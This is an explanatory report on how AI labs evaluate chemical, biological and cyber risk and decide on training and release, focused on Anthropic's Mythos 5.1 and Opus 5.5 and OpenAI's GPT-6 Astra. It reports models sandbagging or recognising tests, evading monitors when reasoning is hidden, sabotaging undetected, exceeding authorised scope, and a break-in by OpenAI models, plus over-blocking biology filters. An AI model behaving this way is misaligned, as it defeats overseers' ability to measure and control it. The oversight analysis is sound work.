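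Anthropic's experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, a copy saved partway through training. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

OpenAI treats a measured ability as a lower bound because a model that fails a task with one set of prompts, tools and time limits might complete it with another. The gap between measured and real ability could be small for a test that the lab has refined over years and large for a new one.

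When the lower bound on a model's capability is just under a threshold, the lab can't be sure whether the model has crossed it and may act as if it has. OpenAI has done this, as mentioned earlier. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025), applying its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out the level of uplift that called for them. Unnecessary safeguards annoy legitimate biologists and lose some sales, whereas missing safeguards could contribute to mass casualties.

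Once a lab has applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, it has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic acknowledges that in such cases it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is a sensible use of staff time, but the public then learns how the company treats the model without learning how dangerous it is.

### What a run of failures can rule out

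A model that fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in four. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which that chance falls to 5% and treat anything higher as ruled out. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

After 100 failures the bound falls to about 3%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 runs without a success, which is feasible for an automated test but not for one where each run takes a biologist a week.

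A 3% success rate may still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. In 100 independent attempts, the model would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Someone attacking software may be able to make that many attempts overnight, but each attempt to grow a virus may take weeks and fresh materials, so the same rate is more reassuring in biology.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If ten attempts all fail for lack of the same laboratory technique, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, because an attacker who knows the technique would get past that obstacle every time.

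### Models that notice the test

Extra runs don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. It might deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than usual in a test of safeguards. Either would make the risk look smaller than it is.

OpenAI and Anthropic both take seriously the possibility that a model can tell when it is being tested. In OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, a tier 1 model can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed, while a tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the limitations section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

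Anthropic's main reply is that it can read the reasoning a model writes before acting. It found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company. It also tests whether models can complete a hidden side task without an automated monitor noticing. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports that the monitor almost always caught Claude Opus 5.5 when it could read the reasoning, but that Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one of the tests when the reasoning was hidden.

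So the defence works as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was one of the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Testing several snapshots during training gives some further protection, because a sudden drop in a dangerous ability would look suspicious, but it would not expose a model that had underperformed from the start. An assessor can reasonably say that the lab looked for sandbagging and found none, but can't give a figure for the chance that some went unnoticed.

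### A trial with real novices

Uplift trials avoid part of this problem because they measure what people achieve with the model's help. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised biology trial with 153 novices. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. The main outcome was finishing a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The researchers estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

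The percentages for the main outcome represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 6 in favour of AI. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised novices' completion rate from about 7% to at least roughly 22%, so it would probably have missed a doubling.

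An assessor may conclude that these models did not enable most novices to complete the work, and that a very large effect under these conditions is unlikely. The result does not rule out uplift, because the estimate for single tasks suggests a modest benefit and its interval includes both a decrease of about a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times. The assessor also can't assume that the result holds for the much stronger models of late 2026. A system card could accurately report "no significant difference", but many readers would misunderstand the phrase.

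The trial also shows that models that do well on written virology questions may give far less help to someone working in a lab. The scores of 0.58 against 0.221 on Anthropic's virology test therefore don't establish that a novice with Mythos 5.1 is better than an expert.

### Asking experts

Trials like this are slow, so labs rely heavily on specialists who spend hours or days with the model, then rate it and add written comments. Other staff arrange the specialists' contracts and access.

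For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and to rate its contribution from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search. A 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 meant using it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could provide.

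The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. Anthropic plotted each rating separately, so readers can see the disagreement. With a panel this small, replacing one chemist could change the apparent result for chemistry. None of Anthropic's experts has yet given any model a 4.

The comments are more informative than the ratings. The model produced optimistic plans, with assurances that practical obstacles were no problem, but readily revised the plans when challenged. It also kept returning to the same design however users prompted it. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. People with enough knowledge to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward.

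Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, ran a separate exercise on a harmless version of the question behind CB-2, which is whether ordinary biologists with AI can match leading specialists. Five biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours working with a language model expert to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists.

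The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical details.

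That finding is in tension with Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace scarce experts. Five teams are too few to settle this, and defending a crop is a different task from designing a weapon. Anthropic's STEM fellows also attempted the offensive task, and raters found their plans only marginally feasible. Still, this is the one result I would pick for a larger study to repeat.

### Testing the safeguards and judging what is left

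OpenAI includes the results of red teaming the protected model in its Safeguards Report. For models it treats as having CB-1 abilities, Anthropic uses real-time classifiers, controls on who may be exempt from them, and security against theft of the weights. It also pays outsiders who report ways around the safeguards, and keeps rapid-response options for when someone finds one.

With its safeguards in place, Anthropic judged the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low, "but still not negligible". OpenAI likewise weighs the scale and probability of the harm against the safeguards and leaves a safety margin. Neither company gives a probability for the remaining risk, so outsiders can't tell whether the two labs mean the same thing by "low".

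The team also has to weigh the safeguards' drawbacks, such as false alarms. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi asked why Fable needed stricter biology filters than Opus 5, when Opus 5 looked marginally better on virology. Anthropic based the decision on more than virology scores, explaining that Opus 5 had other weaknesses, such as misjudging the scope of a task.

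### Writing it up

The staff then write this up for different readers. OpenAI records its assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, written to satisfy regulators, and publishes details in the system card. It checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. A serious incident, or further training that changes what a model can do, may call for an earlier update.

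Anthropic publishes a system card with each model. It also publishes risk reports that cover all its models together, along with its safeguards and security, and it expects to issue one every three to six months. The August 2026 report covers the company's models as of 15 July, so the system card for a model released in September has to describe what has changed since that date.

### Claude Opus 5.5, from test to wording

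Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) gives the chemical and biological judgement in four sentences. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 "as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without its product safeguards and found it broadly as capable as earlier models that it had conservatively treated as able to help with known weapons. It therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same status, CB-1. It had judged Mythos 5.1 in much the same way three weeks before, noting that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed the threshold. The CB-1 status does not mean that Anthropic watched a novice succeed with the model's help.

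The CB-2 judgement also depends on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed similarly across the tests, so the question was whether it still had the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Expert red teamers found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses prevent it from replacing scarce experts.

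Anthropic worded this finding differently in two places. In the system card, it wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, so the model may have improved on others. In the Transparency Hub, it wrote that the model "did not improve on the weaknesses", which suggests no improvement on any of them. The Hub's list of weaknesses for Opus 5.5 leaves out poor strategic judgement, which Anthropic had listed for Mythos 5.1. The model may have improved there, or the summary's writer may have shortened the list. The difference could matter to a reader estimating how close the next model will be.

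Anthropic's confidence is also harder to judge than it was three weeks earlier. In the executive summary for Mythos 5.1, the company said it held its chemical and biological judgement "with some uncertainty". The corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 has no such phrase, although the models performed similarly. Anthropic still acted with some caution. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1, restricting research that could be used for good or harm, even though it had concluded that the model was below CB-2.

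Anthropic then extended the judgement to smaller models. It reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not have reached CB-2 either, because it was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran only automated tests in this field, without human experts. This approach saves a lot of work, but any mistake about Opus 5.5 would also affect the judgements about the smaller models.

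When Anthropic writes in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that external testing was consistent with its determination, it is referring to AI research, so the statement does not support the biological judgement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the evaluators who tested the model before release. METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

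### When the tests run out

For AI research, Anthropic could cite a test built from real engineering problems. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, while the company would expect 85% from a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic's summary includes no comparable figure for new weapons. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 determination rested mostly on the model's failures in red teaming by experts and non-experts.

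One reason is that automated tests saturate, meaning that models score so highly that the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. On a test of covert influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's tier 2 for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Saturation matters less for known biological weapons, because Anthropic already assumes that its leading models are over the threshold. It matters most when a lab wants to argue that a model is still below a threshold.

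In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but argued that the company's process was "breaking down". Writing about Opus 5, he said that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 quotes the company's earlier commitment to write such reports for future frontier models, so that compliance would not rest on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what they can do. The idea is to assume that the model may be dangerous and base the argument on the safeguards instead. According to a summary by hugobowne (*Section 2*), the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall level of risk.

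OpenAI has a similar approach, and calls its decision about a threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". One objection is that a company under pressure to release a model can reach the judgement it wants, and if no single result determines the answer, nobody outside the company can show that the answer was wrong.

The labs can fairly reply that individual tests are often poor, as Anthropic's DNA test shows, and that a rule that followed one mechanically would inherit its faults. Someone has to decide that a test is broken, or that one chemist's 0 deserves less weight than two colleagues' higher ratings. But a lab can use judgement and still commit in advance to what would change its mind. OpenAI's written risk justifications partly do this by naming the conditions that would invalidate them.

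A fixed threshold would also make the judgement easier to check, but the wording of CB-2 has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, and it may well be one, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet, and Anthropic introduced it as models were getting closer to the threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have found it harder to explain why the crop exercise, in which generalists nearly matched specialists, was not evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

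## Who decides whether a model is trained further, used internally or released?

The people who write a risk judgement usually can't act on it alone. At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives, overseen by directors, decide whether the evidence and safeguards are good enough. At Google DeepMind, internal councils make that decision.

A lab faces this decision several times for each model. OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, in which a model trains and runs in closed environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment to customers. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The early reviews matter because a model that can hack could do damage from inside the lab, and thieves could steal its weights before it is released.

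### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report go to the Safety Advisory Group. According to the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group's members are leaders from different departments. The group approves the threat models, oversees the framework, and recommends what safeguards a model needs.

OpenAI says the group's recommendations range from approving deployment to requesting further evaluation or stronger protections. In the pathogen case, the group might accept the safeguards as they stand, or ask for a larger trial with novices or a stricter classifier. The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it, so the group can't block a release on its own.

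The Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI changed the committee's role in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. This gives the committee more power than the advisory group, but its directors work part-time and rely largely on company staff for test results.

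OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the advisory group "may" review its determinations. It did not say whether every decision to move a model to the next stage goes to the group, or only the difficult ones.

OpenAI may also ask independent experts for opinions to help the advisory group assess a proposed deployment, though it does not promise to do so each time. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported a plan for an advisory Frontier Risk Council, in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with the company's teams.

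OpenAI has two sets of rules and a different procedure for changing each. When it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the threshold in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could therefore have to assess a risk under the *Frontier Governance Framework* that doesn't count as severe under the Preparedness Framework.

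The advisory group can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework. The legal department decides which updates the *Frontier Governance Framework* needs. OpenAI presents material changes "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the European Union. OpenAI does not say that either has to approve them. The company also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it has not followed its European commitments, it must write a plan to correct this.

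### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on developing and deploying models to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, and receives reports that someone has broken it. The policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

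The chief executive and the officer get their most detailed evidence from a Risk Report. Anthropic's specialists draft it, and colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Trusted outsiders usually comment as well. The chief executive and the officer receive the draft with these comments, decide whether the assessment is adequate, and settle any resulting plans for development or deployment. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

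Sending the comments with the report is useful because a director who received only the report would not know which objections the executives had read and set aside. But the directors normally learn about these objections after the decision, when changing course would be harder.

The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger because other companies' models already pose it. In that situation, if Anthropic considers the industry's overall level of risk high, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors', what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the reports give Anthropic a way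 to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

This check depends on how the executives describe their own reasoning. If they conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, the board and the trust are notified. If they conclude that the risk is high but that rivals make it unavoidable, the board and the trust get a veto. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the veto would have a reason to prefer the first conclusion, and the two conclusions could be hard to tell apart for a model whose risk is "low, but still not negligible".

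The trust gained some independent powers in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. Even without a request, Anthropic must seek such a review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. GovAI calls this threshold very high.

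Ordinary employees are another check. At least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, and staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not work for the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, it also goes to a director. Anthropic gives the board a quarterly update on all these reports, and about once a year it pays a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

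The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), safeguards and policy work. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and promises to grade its own progress, but the goals are not binding. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them, which were to launch a set of unusually ambitious research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching projects is easier than getting results from them, and Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

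### The pledge Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026, version 3 of the policy took effect and removed Anthropic's best-known promise, which was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic's older promise, in a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, left some room for cases where a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not apply immediately. Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. But the duty rested on Anthropic alone, and a reader could check it without knowing anything about other labs.

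Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of anyone else and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ little on help with known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation continuously. They differ more on models that could automate AI research. For those models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to research stronger security, keep comprehensive logs of AI development and test the model's behaviour, but it does not guarantee that these measures will be enough.

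Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build safeguards and others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as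 good as theirs. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Both promises depend on information about rivals that Anthropic expects it will often lack. They also apply only to highly capable models, so they may not yet have affected any decision. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 was well short of being able to replace the company's researchers. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. A cautious chief executive could use that freedom, but it isn't a commitment that employees and outsiders could hold a less cautious one to.

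How much was lost depends on whether a pause by one lab would make the world safer. Anthropic is right that pausing alone would not stop anyone else. But every leading lab can make the same argument, and each can sincerely believe it is more careful than the others. Anthropic's argument also leaves out that a pause that set the lab back might persuade governments or competitors that the danger was real. I think the argument describes the incentives reasonably, but it is a weaker reason to give up the commitment before the situation had arisen.

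### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's internal reviewers have more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company listed three bodies that might approve its response to a model nearing a threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.)

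If a Google DeepMind model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare a safety case. The company makes the model generally available only after the appropriate body finds the case adequate, so an unsatisfied council can delay the release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

The company chooses which council is "appropriate" to review a model. All three councils are internal, and Google employees may hesitate to refuse a launch that their executives want. Google DeepMind may have changed these arrangements since 2025.

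The table compares the three labs' published procedures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts | Specialists who draft the Risk Report, and colleagues and outsiders who comment on it | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The appropriate internal council |
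| Who else can stop a release | Safety and Security Committee, by delaying it | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if marginal risk is a major part of the case | No outside body with a formal veto |
| Who approves new rules | Leadership, with board committee oversight | Board, after consulting the trust | Google DeepMind |
| What the lab publishes | Frameworks, system cards | Policy and change log, Risk Reports with redactions, Roadmap, system cards | Framework, model cards |

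### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published an unusually full account of its decisions on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. A break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models in July 2026 affected how the company handled Astra, though Astra was not involved.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then considered each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment.

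On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

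Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should respond to Critical cyber ability by halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. While still developing its requirements, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls instead of halting everything. One defence is that it wrote new controls at once and stopped whatever failed them. Another is that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "reached", but this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of treating models as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. On a stricter reading, the company should have finished the standard before training.

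On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described a new alarm system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

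This is the clearest case of staff below the executives having the authority to stop something. If the team is unsure, it pauses the work by default. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity, so someone senior must have approved the expense. However, the authority covers only an individual training run or test, and staff can't use it to block a release.

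OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally designated the model Critical four days later (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). So OpenAI had decided that the run could safely continue before it made the designation.

The evidence had become much stronger since early August. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that developers had disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's definition of Critical ability involves "many hardened real-world critical systems", so staff had to extrapolate from a few targets, and they chose the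 more cautious conclusion.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring to catch the rest. In another test, the company gave the models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

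OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's strongest cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged this would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate repair work on their systems. The general release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

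On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in its monitoring of Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI released Astra anyway because these results came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade monitoring, and because it judged Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions. The argument is fair, but it makes the release depend more on Astra behaving well and less on OpenAI's ability to detect when it doesn't.

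On 28 September Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised its predecessor, Astra, for staying within its scope. The reported reason for shelving the new model was therefore a change in behaviour, and OpenAI did not need to find that the model had crossed a new capability threshold. In November OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

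Much less is known about what the staff advised. In its announcements from 7 August to 3 September, OpenAI credits internal evaluations, expert assessments and an investigation, but does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, any recommendation it made, or who accepted it. The first announcement came about a week after OpenAI had reportedly split up the Preparedness team, so it is unclear even who would normally have written the judgement. OpenAI's staff presumably produced the test results that led to GPT-6.1 Astra being stopped, but it is not publicly known whether they also recommended stopping it or whether any executive resisted.

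### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. The main written argument for safety would then come much earlier. It would have to show that it is safe to keep making a model more capable before anyone knows exactly what it will be able to do, whereas a safety case for release has to show that a finished product is safe enough for its customers.

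Suppose a lab wants to continue a training run for another month. It might claim that the model will not cause serious harm outside the training environment during that time. To support this, staff could argue that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that someone would stop the run in time. Each part needs evidence, such as failed escape attempts by other strong models or records of how quickly teams responded to earlier alarms. The case would also need an expiry condition, because the model may gain new hacking skills halfway through the month that invalidate the argument that it can't reach the internet.

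The Astra findings show how hard the second step could be. Staff would have to show that the model cannot hide its intentions from the monitors, that it is not inclined to, or that another safeguard would work even if the monitors failed.

OpenAI has proposed that outside assessors examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and release, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). The assessors would check whether real data support the company's claims, whether the stated conditions held at every stage, and whether the training methods reward a model for deception, sabotage or getting round restrictions. OpenAI and the assessors would agree the scope in advance and register the safety claims under review, which would make it harder to alter a claim after seeing the results. The company said it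 was already discussing pilot projects with several organisations.

Pausing a training run can also leave a very expensive cluster of chips idle or force the lab to reschedule everything that depends on it, whereas delaying a release costs sales. Reviewers would therefore feel pressure to accept a case that is nearly good enough. OpenAI's requirement will matter most if it specifies, before the run starts, who may reject the case and how long the run can wait.

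### When the lab can overrule its advisers and rewrite its rules

Critics object that a lab's advisers are its employees, that executives can overrule them, and that the company can rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient. All three points are true of OpenAI's formal arrangements. At Anthropic, two people make the decision. One is the officer responsible for the safety policy, which is better than an advisory role, but the other is the chief executive.

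OpenAI's changes to its own rules partly support the objection. Its framework originally allowed the release only of models rated "medium" risk or lower, but Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision could allow the release of even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts disagreed about the revision as a whole, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily. In August 2026, days after concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again.

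Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Earlier, in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, reasoning that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. That explanation is plausible, but a lab can also improve its compliance record by changing the rules it misses.

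But some revisions strengthen the rules. Anthropic's changes in 2026 included new powers for the trust and a duty to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. The July version added that duty but also reduced the number of employees who are certain to see a full report.

The labs have good reasons for wanting some flexibility in their safety policies. Anthropic found that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also found that lists of specific safeguards for future models were too rigid. OpenAI argues that sharing its latest thinking is important because the field changes fast, and that experience has taught it which risks to prioritise. Nobody in 2023 could have written a sensible detailed standard for monitoring hundreds of cooperating AI agents. METR lists plans for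 updating the policy among the common elements of the labs' frameworks, alongside conditions for halting development.

These reasons support changing the tests and safeguards, but they give much less support for changing how much risk is acceptable, or who must agree to it, while a model is awaiting a decision. A lab could revise its evaluations every month and still promise to hold any model already in testing to the old threshold, or to the stricter of the old and new ones. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy, so the executives who want to release a model can't change the policy by themselves. This gives some protection, and more than OpenAI's promise to present changes for oversight.

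Rewriting a framework can also change what outsiders can enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. Under such laws, a vague framework gives a regulator little to check, and a company that expects a regulator to read its framework has a reason to promise less.

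The Astra decisions are some evidence against the most cynical version of the objection. OpenAI gave up weeks of training, accepted a substantial monitoring burden and withheld a model it had planned to sell. But the first pause followed a public break-in at another company, when OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to be careful. Advisers have the hardest job when no incident has occurred, a competitor has just released something better, and the only evidence of danger is a few ambiguous test results. Outsiders would learn more about advisers' influence from a published account of such a case, including what the advisers recommended and whether the executives followed it, than from another revision of the framework.

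## What do laws and agreements with governments require of these teams?

Until August 2025, the labs' frameworks were promises that each company could rewrite. The European Union and several American states now require the largest developers to publish such frameworks, write down why they consider a model safe enough to release, and report serious accidents. The laws mostly let each company choose its own threshold. In the pathogen case, no statute would define how much help to novices is too much, but several would require the lab to record its answer and show it to someone.

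### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding and puts extra duties on makers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in that category. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and a lab that does not sign it must still meet the Act's obligations in some other way. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

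The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, first requires a lab to write a framework that defines measurable tiers of risk, justifies them, and describes the safeguards each tier would call for. The lab must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Threat modellers who have dealt with the lone novice would therefore have to forecast when a model could help an expert design a new pathogen. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its European framework, contains no such dates, so outsiders can't compare the forecasts with what happens. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, gets the full, unredacted framework.

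The lab must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. This report justifies the decision to accept the model's risks and gives the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so engineers have to keep usable records of their test runs. The report must also describe how the lab decided to proceed. OpenAI's public account of GPT-6 Astra left out its Safety Advisory Group's advice, but if OpenAI followed the Code, the AI Office should at least know how the lab made its decision.

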